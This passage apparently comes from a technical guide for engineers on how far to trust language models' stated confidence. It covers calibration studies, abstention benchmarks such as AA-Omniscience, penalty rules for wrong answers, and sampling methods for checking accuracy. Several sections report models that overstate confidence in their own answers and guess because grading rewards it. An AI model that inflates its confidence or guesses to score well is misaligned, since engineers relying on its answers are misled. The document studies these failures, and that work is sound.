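As noted for telecom, Gemma 3 and GPT-5.2 were more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. Across all six open-weight models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, presenting an answer as the model's own raised its stated confidence by an average of 18 percentage points on multiple-choice questions. The increase ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 points for Qwen3 30B. When the models chose from a scale of "very low" to "very high" instead of giving a percentage, the average increase was equivalent to 27 points.

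The model was asked about each of the four options separately. Only one can be right, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. They totalled 198% to 315% for the model's own answers, depending on the wording of the question, and 135% to 243% for the user's. The model was therefore very overconfident in both cases, and attributing the answer to the model made the overconfidence worse.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend moving the model's answer into the user's message before asking the model how confident it is. This takes little effort, but their main test was biased towards it. Three-quarters of the answers were wrong by design, so almost any general reduction in confidence would improve calibration. In normal use, the model has picked the answer itself and may be right 80% or 90% of the time. On easy questions, where models are often already underconfident, the change could make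 calibration worse.

The increase also appeared when the questions had no answer options, averaging about 10 points on school mathematics and 16 on open-ended general knowledge. On the mathematics questions, it was below 2 points for Qwen3 30B and Gemma 3 27B, so the bias may matter less where a larger model can check an answer by recalculating it.

In one of Michael and colleagues' question sets, models differed widely in their confidence in answers presented as their own. The researchers told each model that it had already answered a question about a short passage, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The researchers had actually supplied the answers, and 52% were right. Claude Sonnet 4's confidence averaged 96%, compared with 60% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 54% for o3. The researchers did not attribute the answers to anyone else for comparison, so the bias towards a model's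 own answers may explain only part of Claude Sonnet 4's result.

Asking a model to find flaws in its reasoning can improve calibration more than simply asking it to review that reasoning. Mei and colleagues gave a model's reasoning to a fresh session and asked for a new confidence estimate. A neutral request slightly increased the average ECE, while an instruction to identify flaws usually reduced it. In one example, a model dated an artist's commission to 1961 with 75% confidence, when the correct year was 1969. After a review that criticized the reasoning's reliance on "inexact biographical guesses", the confidence fell to 20%. Asking for flaws improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

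The wording of the user's message also affects confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' prompt presented the answer without saying whether the user believed it. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a user's opinion raised models' confidence, most of all on hard questions. An engineer who writes "I think the limit is 250 MPa" may therefore replace one bias with another.

### Self-knowledge or apparent difficulty

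A model might give low confidence because it can partly detect its own weaknesses, or because the question would look hard to any model. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tried to separate these explanations by testing 20 models on six question sets, covering general facts, law, mathematics and scientific programming. Before each model attempted a question, they asked it whether it could answer, yes or no. They then compared the models in pairs. If confidence reflected a model's own abilities, a model that replied yes should have done better on that question than one that replied no.

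The measure of this relationship runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. It averaged 0.037 on general facts and 0.025 on olympiad mathematics. Even these small values came largely from pairs in which one model was more accurate overall. Comparing a weak model that always answers no with a strong model that always answers yes will produce apparent evidence of self-knowledge, even though neither model's answers vary by question. Among models of similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared on all but one question set.

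The exception was a set of mathematics problems, where the average was 0.072. The relationship came mostly from pairs of one reasoning model and one ordinary model. Moran and Whiting found that when asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it first and based their reply on the result. Such a reply can be useful to an engineer, but it requires an attempt at the problem and doesn't show that the model can predict its performance beforehand.

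The same questions tended to look hard to all the models. On general facts, a single shared scale of apparent difficulty accounted for about 55% of the variation in their confidence. Its correlation with actual difficulty was 0.59 over all questions, but only 0.23 after Moran and Whiting removed those on which nearly all the models agreed or performed alike. On scientific programming, the closest of the six sets to engineering work, the same step lowered the correlation from 0.28 to 0.15. A question about a familiar clause looks easy to every model even if a recent amendment has changed the clause, so all of them may be confident simply because it is familiar.

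Other models' judgements predicted whether a model would solve a problem at least as well as its own did. Moran and Whiting asked GPT-4o 20 times whether it could solve each mathematics problem, and the share of yes replies predicted its success with an AUROC of 0.63. Asking every model once and averaging their judgements gave 0.74. For Llama 3.1 70B on scientific programming, the AUROC was 0.59 using its own replies and 0.66 using the average across models.

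The forecasts in Khaitan and colleagues' study were a severe test because they were yes-or-no judgements made before any attempt. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes this confidence before reasoning, about whether the model can solve the question, from confidence afterwards, about whether a particular answer is right. Engineers usually see the second kind, which can draw on the model's working.

Models have individual weaknesses, even if their confidence doesn't reveal them. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compared attempts on equally difficult questions, measuring difficulty by how many other models had solved each one. A model's own past results still helped to predict its errors, but another model's results did not. As with GPT-3.5's code, a record of a model's past answers in the relevant field can provide information that its confidence doesn't.

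### Choosing between models

Confidence Bench has 200 questions, 50 each on spatial reasoning, precise calculation, recall of particular words from well-known books, and facts a model could not know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each of the 15 models answered every question three times. A volunteer answered every question once, with internet access and one minute per question.

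The table shows six of the models and the volunteer. The last column is the skill score, calculated from the published results. A score of 0 is again no better than always giving the overall accuracy as the confidence.

| Respondent | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 | 0.35 |
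| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 | 0.44 |
| Volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.096 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 | −0.48 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model but not the best calibrated. ffrench-Constant and colleagues rank Claude Opus 4.6 first, although its Brier score was lower than Gemini's only before rounding. Their skill scores differed more. Gemini got its Brier score mainly by being right more often, while Claude's confidence was a better guide to which answers were wrong. GPT-5 had the lowest ECE, but by a margin too small to matter.

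Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were right equally often, but Gemini's stated confidence was no more useful than attaching 69% to every answer. A team that chose between them on accuracy alone would miss this. The reports that accompany new models may not show it either. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reviewed those for nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any.

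The ranking may not carry over to engineering. A model can get much of its skill on Confidence Bench by recognising the type of question and giving high confidence for calculations and 25% for the kiosk. Technical questions within one field are more alike, and an engineer needs to know which of two similar-looking clause limits is wrong. The word-recall questions are the nearest equivalent, but there are only 50 of them.

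The table includes none of the newest models, and results on later models are also mixed. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90 or more out of 100, so its scores are of little use for separating more reliable answers from less reliable ones. Claude Fable 5's confidence varied more. In the version of the test without buried evidence, 95% of its 97 answers with a confidence of 90 or above were right, compared with 65% of the 20 answers between 80 and 89.

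Claude Fable 5's result was much weaker on a different task. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked models to judge the age of a text's author, and the correlation between Claude Fable 5's confidence and its being right was only 0.12. The correlation was close to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and −0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate model on Confidence Bench, so Gemini tended to be slightly more confident when it was wrong.

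## Questions a model may decline: the AA-Omniscience test

Most of the tests described so far made a model answer every question and then compared its confidence with its accuracy. AA-Omniscience, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025, lets models decline to answer (called abstention) and deducts points for wrong answers.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of the test, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documentation and other authoritative sources, and removed questions that were ambiguous or too easy for current models. Every question has a short, exact answer, such as the higher heating value of coal coke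 in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. Models have to answer from memory, without search or documents. The prompt tells them that it is better to admit not knowing than to give a wrong answer.

A second model grades the replies. For coal coke, 24.8 is right, 25 is partly right because it lacks the decimal, and 28.0 is wrong. If the model replies that it would need to check a table, it has declined. A right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one. Declined and partly right answers earn nothing:

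net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

Only three of the 36 models tested at launch scored above zero, which is the score a model would get by declining every question. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

### The hallucination rate is not an error rate

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate" for each model (a hallucination is a plausible but false statement):

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

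The hallucination rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer on the questions it fails to get right, but a reader could easily mistake it for the share of all answers that are wrong. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 68% and a hallucination rate of 70%. Out of 100 questions, it gets 68 right. If none of its answers are partly right, it gets about 22 of the other 32 wrong and declines about 10. About 22 of its 90 answers are then wrong, or roughly one in four.

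A low hallucination rate can also be misleading. The last two columns of this table are calculated from three models' accuracy and hallucination rates at launch, and they leave out partly right answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong per 100 questions | Share of given answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 39% | 81% | 49 | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39 | 50% |
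| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22 | 58% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku's hallucination rate was less than a third of GPT-5's, but the answers it gave were wrong about as often. It declined most of the questions it couldn't answer, but it got so few right that errors still made up more than half of what it did answer. An engineer who is about to use an answer needs the figure in the last column. With accuracy A and hallucination rate H, it is

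share of given answers that are wrong = H(1 − A) / (A + H(1 − A))

All these error rates are for questions chosen to be hard. On routine questions they should be lower.

### Knowing more or declining more

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it for that reason, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* had Gemini 4 Carbon in first place with a net score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. The published scores are enough to work out roughly what Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1 did with 100 questions:

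| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68 | 59 |
| Wrong | 22 | 5 |
| Declined or partly right | 10 | 37 |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% |
| Share of given answers that were wrong | 24% | 7% |

Claude Fable 5.1 gave about 9 more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, and about 17 more wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 is the better choice only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about half the benefit of a right one. That may be true when an engineer is collecting ideas to check later, but it is very unlikely when the answer is a design limit.

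The comparison holds for one prompt, in which both models were told that declining was better than answering wrongly, but not how much better. A stricter instruction might make Claude Fable 5.1 decline more. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but that rate alone isn't enough to choose a model, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

Artificial Analysis also charts the results by domain and, for software engineering, by programming language. The colour scale runs from the worst to the best model in each domain, so an engineer can use the charts to draw up a shortlist but not to estimate how often a model will be wrong. Rankings differ between domains. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus led in software engineering and Grok 4 in science, engineering and mathematics, where Grok 4 Fast came seventh despite being sixteenth overall. A team can run the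 600 questions that Artificial Analysis has published, but Jackson and colleagues warn that these are too few for reliable results in a single domain.

### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the guessing to how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, so they end up favouring versions that guess.

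Some errors arise earlier, when a model first learns to predict text. Birthdays, unlike spelling, follow no pattern that a model could learn. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model at this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Many values in engineering standards probably resemble birthdays, because a committee chose them and few documents repeat them. Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but declining would lower its score under the usual grading.

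For example, in a follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested two small OpenAI models on the factual questions of SimpleQA. Three of the paper's four authors have worked at OpenAI.

| Result on SimpleQA | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Declined | 63.2% | 2.6% |
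| Right when told never to decline | 21.8% | 20.2% |

Compared with GPT-5-mini, o4-mini's accuracy was 4.6 points higher and its rate of wrong answers was 56 points higher, or about 12 extra wrong answers for each extra right one. Its lead in accuracy came from guessing, since GPT-5-mini got slightly more right when both models had to answer every question. The usual grading, which ranks models by accuracy, would still put o4-mini first and so reward it for guessing, though this doesn't prove that o4-mini learned to guess from such grading.

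### The t/(1 − t) rule

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to take points off for wrong answers and to tell the model how many. They start from a threshold t, the probability of being right above which the model should answer. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

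points from answering. Answering pays when this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, gives

p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0

The left side simplifies to p − t, so answering pays only when p is greater than t.

With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 0.9/0.1 = 9 points. A model that is 95% likely to be right gains 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points on average by answering. At 90% it averages zero, the same as for declining, and at 80% it loses a point on average. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2), and with t = 0.5 it is 1 point, as in AA-Omniscience. To maximise its AA-Omniscience score, a model should therefore answer any question it is more than 50% likely to get right, which is a very low threshold for engineering work. The right value of t depends on how serious an error would be, and Kalai and colleagues note that a made-up elevator capacity does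 more harm than a made-up acronym.

With a 9-point penalty for each wrong answer, Gemini 4 Carbon's November results would score about 18 points per 100 questions, and Claude Fable 5.1's would score about −130. Neither model was told of this penalty, so these scores don't show whether the models can take one into account.

The rule also works only if the model's confidence is accurate. Suppose a model answers when it is 90% confident, but such answers are right only 70% of the time. With a penalty of 9 points for a wrong answer, it will lose an average of 2 points on each question it answers this way, so it would score higher by declining them all.

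### Do models follow the rule?

Kalai and colleagues tried the rule on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. They stated it in an equivalent form, in which a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns t and a wrong answer earns nothing. With one exception, the models declined more often each time t went up. But they still declined far too rarely, and when t was 0.75 or 0.9, all four scored worse than a model that declined every question.

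Stating the rule still helped at t = 0.5, where a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains. It raised GPT-5's net score, on AA-Omniscience's scale, from 5 to 18. The score was higher still, at 28, when Kalai and colleagues had GPT-5 answer each question twice without stating any rule and counted the question as declined if the two answers disagreed. For Grok 4, the two methods worked about equally well.

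Smaller models hardly responded to the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave the same rule to four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of its training, and asked them general-knowledge questions. At a threshold of 0.75, they declined 20% of the questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the share they declined by less than one percentage point. Without it, they declined slightly fewer questions at the higher threshold.

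A model that believes nearly all its answers are less than 50% likely to be right would also decline about equally often at every threshold. But some of the models' decisions do not fit any fixed belief. Without the added line, they declined some questions at one threshold but answered them at a higher one, and one model did this on 40% of the questions. Moon also showed the models one of their own answers, stated the probability that it was right, and asked whether they would give it or abstain. If the stated probability is 80%, a model should give the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and withhold it at 0.9. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.04.

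These results may not apply to the largest models, since the four that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the threshold. But the results show that a model can decline questions very often without following the rule it was given.

Applying the threshold outside the model solves part of the problem. Moon had each model judge whether its own answer was true, recalibrated the resulting probability, and had a program withhold the answer if that probability was below the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the program let through 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were right. With the "I abstain" line, the models themselves answered only 7% of the questions and got 82% of those right. The program's advantage depended on the questions used for recalibration. After recalibration on one set of trivia questions, the program was tested on a different set at a threshold of 0.75 and scored worse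 than if it had declined every question.

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-5 mini about mostly obscure facts and offered 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for declining. If p is the probability that the model's answer is right, answering has a higher expected score than declining when p − (1 − p) > 0.4, or p > 0.7. The prompt also asked the model to state its confidence and advised it to follow five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. After each refusal, the researchers made the model guess so they could see what answer it had withheld.

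| Method | Questions answered | Share of given answers that were wrong | Right answers given | Wrong answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra instruction | 97% | 53% | 99% | 5% |
| "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 22% | 47% | 88% |
| I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 81% | 64% |
| Most confident 56% of answers | 56% | 32% | 82% | 66% |

I-CALM prevented many errors while keeping most of the right answers, but it did not make GPT-5 mini follow the rule. If the model had answered only when it was more than 70% likely to be right, more than 70% of its answers would have been right, but only about 64% were. For the last row, the researchers instead ranked the answers by stated confidence and kept the same number from the top. This worked slightly better than I-CALM for GPT-5 mini but worse for the two other models in the comparison.

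The size of the penalty made almost no difference. In a version without the five principles, 42% of the given answers were wrong. Raising the penalty from 1 point to 100 should have restricted the model to answers it was more than 99% likely to get right, but the share of wrong answers stayed at about 42%. When the reward for declining was raised to 40 points, the model had no reason to answer, since a right answer earned only 1. GPT-5 mini declined more often, but it still gave about two-thirds of its right answers, and 28% of the answers it gave were wrong. An instruction such as "Answer only if you are 90% sure" is therefore best read as a request for caution, and a team has to measure its effect.

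### What an engineer gains and loses

If a model gives a wrong pipe diameter with 40% confidence, someone can still copy the number into a drawing. Declining to answer prevents this, which matters most when a program passes answers straight to the next calculation without using the confidence.

However, a refusal doesn't show what confidence threshold the model applied. If the model gives a confidence figure instead, an engineer can recalibrate it and choose a threshold to suit the task, such as 95% for a pressure vessel or 70% for a rough estimate, rather than accept one set by the prompt and the model's training. An engineer would also still want a confidence figure for each question the model answers, because Gemini 4 Carbon's decision to answer doesn't distinguish its 5 wrong answers from its 59 right ones.

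Declining lowers coverage, the share of questions that get an answer. With the plain "I don't know" instruction in the table above, GPT-5 mini withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right. For every 100 AA-Omniscience questions, an engineer who used Gemini 4 Carbon instead of Claude Fable 5.1 would have about 27 more to look up and about 17 fewer wrong answers. That is roughly three extra look-ups for every two errors avoided, or about 15 minutes per avoided error if a look-up takes ten minutes.

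With longer answers, a model could decline only the part it is unsure of. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* trains models to leave out the parts of an answer they are likely to get wrong, or to stop with the words "Unsure from Here". A setting controls how much completeness the model gives up for correctness, and the tests include mathematics and coding. In a beam calculation, such a model might work out the loads and the bending moment, then stop at the deflection limit, which the engineer would have to look up in the design code.

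## Checking a sample: how an engineering team can measure accuracy on its own questions

Published tests can help a team choose a model, but they can't show how often the model will be wrong about the team's own codes, materials and calculations. To find that out, someone has to check the model's answers, and teams usually have time to check only some of them. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) explains how to choose which answers to check and how precise the resulting estimate is. Six of the eight researchers work in civil engineering or transport.

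The paper tests its method on multiple-choice questions with known answers, 8,000 from MMLU-Pro and 1,000 from MMMU-Pro. MMLU-Pro is text-only and covers many academic subjects, including engineering, while MMMU-Pro's questions include images. The paper gives no separate result for engineering on either set.

### Calibration on the two question sets

On MMLU-Pro, each model had to choose an option, justify it in at most 30 words, and give the probability that the option was right as a whole number from 1 to 100. Answers with higher stated confidence were generally right more often. Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated of the ten models, and several others were strongly overconfident.

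All eight models tested on MMMU-Pro were overconfident. Claude Sonnet 5's average confidence was 10.1 points above its accuracy. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.108, or 10.8 points, so almost all of its miscalibration was overconfidence. The largest gap between confidence and accuracy for any model was 59.6 points. Every model answered at least 27.2% of the questions correctly, so the model with that gap had an average confidence of at least 86.8% and an accuracy of at most 40.4%.

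The MMMU-Pro questions were the first 1,000 in the file rather than a random selection. If the file groups questions by subject, the results may not represent the whole set. A team that tests a model on the first chapters of a design code would have the same problem.

### A random sample from each group

The method uses stated confidence to sort the answers, without trusting it as a probability:

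1. Ask the model all the questions and record each answer with its stated confidence.
2. Divide the answers into groups by confidence. Choi and colleagues started with five equal ranges and merged neighbouring ones until each group had at least 25 answers.
3. Pick answers at random within each group and check them against the standard or another trusted source.
4. Weight each group's accuracy by the group's share of all the answers, and add up the results.

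estimated accuracy = Σ over groups of (share of all answers) × (share right among those checked)

Suppose a team has 1,000 answers in the same proportions as the first worked example, so 600 of the 800 with 95% confidence are right, and 100 of the 200 with 60%. The team doesn't know this, or that the true accuracy is 70%. It checks 100 answers from each group:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Checked | Right | Contribution to the estimate |
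|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 800 | 100 | 74 | 0.8 × 74% = 59.2% |
| 60% | 200 | 100 | 52 | 0.2 × 52% = 10.4% |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 126 | 69.6% |

Without the weights, the estimate would be 126 out of 200, or 63%. That is too low because half the checks went to a group with only a fifth of the answers.

The stated confidences only label the groups, so the estimate would be the same if the labels were "red" and "blue" instead of 95% and 60%. A random sample from a group has, on average, the same accuracy as the whole group, so the weighted sum is correct on average however bad the calibration is. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, grouping would not make the estimate more precise.

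Checking only the low-confidence answers may suit a busy team, but it misses any high-confidence errors and doesn't show the overall accuracy. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes a similar practice among researchers who use models to label texts. In the example, checking all 200 answers with 60% confidence would uncover 100 errors, which the team could then correct, but it would miss the 200 errors with 95% confidence. The team would know that 100 answers are right and 100 are wrong, but the other 800 would be unchecked, so the accuracy could be anywhere between 10% and 90%. In the hydraulic engineering test, this method would have missed most of GLM-4-32B's errors, because they had the top confidence rating.

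Choi and colleagues simulated such checks on GPT-5.5, which got 80.5% of the MMLU-Pro questions right. They drew 200 answers, estimated the accuracy from those alone, and repeated this 5,000 times. The typical (root-mean-square) error of the estimate was 4.56 percentage points when they checked the same number of answers from every group, and 2.46 points when they checked each group in proportion to its size.

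A random sample of 200, drawn without groups, would have a typical error of about 2.8 points. Proportional sampling therefore made 200 checks as good as 250 random ones, a useful but modest gain. Splitting the checks equally among the groups made them only as good as about 75 random ones, because most of GPT-5.5's answers were in the high-confidence groups and an equal split puts many of the checks in groups that hardly affect the total.

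In theory, a team can reduce the error slightly by also giving more checks to groups with accuracy near 50%, where results vary most. Even with the true accuracies known in advance, this lowered GPT-5.5's typical error only from 2.46 to 2.41 points. A real team would first have to estimate those accuracies from a pilot sample, so proportional sampling is the sensible default.

An equal split helps when a team wants to draw a reliability diagram or learn how far to trust answers at 60% confidence, because it gives small groups more checks. With 200 proportional checks, a group that holds 3% of the answers gets about six checks, too few to measure its accuracy. The team can still estimate overall accuracy from an equal split if it weights each group's accuracy by the group's share of all answers.

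### How many checks

Choi and colleagues give a bound that holds whatever the model's accuracy is. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which also made the telecom system of Hou and colleagues so cautious. For n checks in proportion to group size,

P(estimate is off by ε or more) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

To keep this probability below 5% for an error of 5 points, a team needs

n ≥ ln(2 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) = 738

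The bound is safe but pessimistic. For 200 checks, it allows the estimate to miss by 5 points or more up to 74% of the time. With GPT-5.5's typical error of 2.46 points, it would really happen about 4% of the time. The usual formula for a random sample, 1.96² × p(1 − p) / ε², is more realistic but requires a guess at the accuracy p:

| Margin at 95% confidence | Hoeffding bound | Accuracy near 50% | Accuracy near 80% |
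|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 185 | 97 | 62 |
| 5 points | 738 | 385 | 246 |
| 2.5 points | 2,952 | 1,537 | 984 |

A team that expects about 80% accuracy can plan for 250 checks. It needs 738 only if it wants a guarantee that holds whatever the accuracy is. Halving the margin of error quadruples the number of checks in every column.

The usual formula breaks down in small samples. If 19 of 20 checked answers are right, it gives an accuracy between 85% and 105%, and if all 20 are right, it gives exactly 100% with no uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such intervals for small tests. It found that bootstrap intervals, which resample the same few results many times, also perform poorly. For right-or-wrong results from 15 to 100 questions, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends the Wilson interval:

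[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If a model answers 19 of 20 questions correctly, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for its accuracy is 76% to 99%. A team that reports "95% accurate" after 20 checks could therefore be using a model that is wrong almost a quarter of the time.

Some uses need evidence that errors are rare. If the true error rate is 1%, the chance of finding no errors in n random checks is 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 299, so 299 checks without an error show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. If the team finds one error, it needs 473 checks in total to support the same claim. The team should decide how many checks to run and how many errors to allow before it starts, because otherwise it could keep checking until the results looked good by chance.

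A model can also fail this test while meeting the standard. If its true error rate is 0.5%, it has a 22% chance of getting through 299 checks without an error. At 0.1%, the chance is 74%. Bad models tend to fail much sooner. If 5% of a model's answers are wrong, 59 checks will reveal at least one error 95% of the time.

These numbers apply to whichever group of answers the team samples. To show that answers the model gives with at least 95% confidence are wrong less than 1% of the time, the team has to draw all 299 checks from that group.

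### What the estimate depends on

Choi and colleagues estimate the accuracy of a fixed set of answers. A team normally wants to predict how the model will do on next month's questions, which is harder because the sample has to resemble those questions. Questions from past projects are a better source than questions written for the test, which tend to be clearer than real ones.

Related questions also give less information than the same number of unrelated ones. A model that has learned an old edition of a clause will probably get every question about that clause wrong. Suppose 200 checked questions cover 20 clauses, with ten questions on each, and the correlation between results on the same clause is 0.3. Those 200 checks predict accuracy on other clauses about as well as 54 independent checks would.

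The people who check the answers also make mistakes, which shift the measured accuracy. Choi and colleagues show how to correct for this when the checker's own error rates are known. Missed errors also weaken a clean record. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) makes this adjustment for reviewers who look for faults in tests of AI systems. By the same arithmetic, the number of checks without an error that a team needs is:

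| Error rate to rule out | Checker finds every error | Finds 80% | Finds half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 74 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 598 |

A second engineer could recheck some of the answers the first one passed, to see how many errors get through. Open-ended answers will need this most, but Choi and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions.

Finally, the results describe one version of a model, with one prompt and one set of settings. A provider can change the model without telling its customers. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offer dated or numbered versions, but only five document a version that customers can pin, and only two publish which version each general model name currently refers to. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" while it replaced the model behind it several times. None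 of the nine publishes enough for an outsider to verify that the model it serves is the one its safety documents describe.

In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote passed all its tests one day and failed one the next. The cause could be an unannounced change to the model or randomness in its output, and one case isn't enough to tell which. Across several Claude versions in the same trial, database and login functions stayed stable while tasks with structured data changed more, a difference that an average over all tasks could hide.

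After a model update, the old estimate no longer applies, but the team can put the same questions to the new version and count the results that changed. Suppose the old version got 160 of 200 right, and the new one gets 14 of those wrong but corrects 4 earlier errors, for a total of 150. The drop from 80% to 75% is smaller than the margin of error on either figure, which is more than 5 points, but 14 of the 18 changed results got worse. Under the version of McNemar's test that Arawjo recommends for paired results, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time if the update had made no real difference.

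### A second model as the checker

At ten minutes each, 738 checks take 123 hours, so a team will want to automate them. Some tasks have a built-in check, such as running a program, but knowledge questions don't, because a wrong answer is as well formed as the right one, as *Can You Check That?* (2026) notes about TeleQnA, the telecom question set. Even built-in checks can miss errors. On two sets of computer logs, 28% and 30% of the results that passed the automatic checks were wrong.

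The obvious alternative is a second model, usually called a judge. It avoids the bias of a model that reviews its own answers, but it makes mistakes of its own. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a judge produces these verdicts:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 80 right answers | 76 | 4 |
| 20 wrong answers | 8 | 12 |

The judge is correct on 88 of the 100 answers, which sounds good until one notices that a judge that accepted everything would be correct on 80. It accepts 84 answers, so the model looks 4 points more accurate than it is. If the team knows that the judge accepts 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, it can correct the figure:

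accuracy = (share accepted − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = (0.84 − 0.40) / 0.55 = 0.80

However, the team can learn these two rates only by having people check answers, and it has to check about 125 to find 25 wrong ones. With 25 wrong answers, its estimate of the 40% rate has a typical error of 10 points, which leads to an error of 3.6 points in the corrected accuracy. The team could have estimated accuracy from the 125 human checks alone, with the same typical error of 3.6 points.

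Choi and colleagues had each of eight models judge the answers of the other seven, giving 56 pairs of judge and judged model on each question set. They then calculated how many human checks each pair would need to match the precision of direct checking. Using a judge reduced that number for only 6 of the 56 pairs on MMLU-Pro and for none on MMMU-Pro. These figures overstate the judge's benefit, because they assume unlimited verdicts and leave out the human checks needed to find enough wrong answers.

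Using a model as a judge saved the most human checks when GPT-5.5 judged Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. Direct checking would take 1.45 times as many human checks as using the judge. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, 84% of its verdicts were correct, but using it would take four times as many human checks as doing without it. These figures and GPT-5.5's accuracy imply that Claude Sonnet 5 accepted more than half of the wrong answers. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.5 as a judge accepted 84% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones.

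Judges accept so many wrong answers partly because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. So a judge from another company helps less than one might expect. If both models learned the superseded clause, the judge will accept an answer that gives the old limit.

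The cost of running the judge matters less. In the six favourable pairs, the judge saved money if a human check cost more than a break-even price, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55 and was below $5 in five of them. An engineer's time would usually cost more than that. In the other 50 pairs, the judge would not be worthwhile under this calculation, however much a human check cost.

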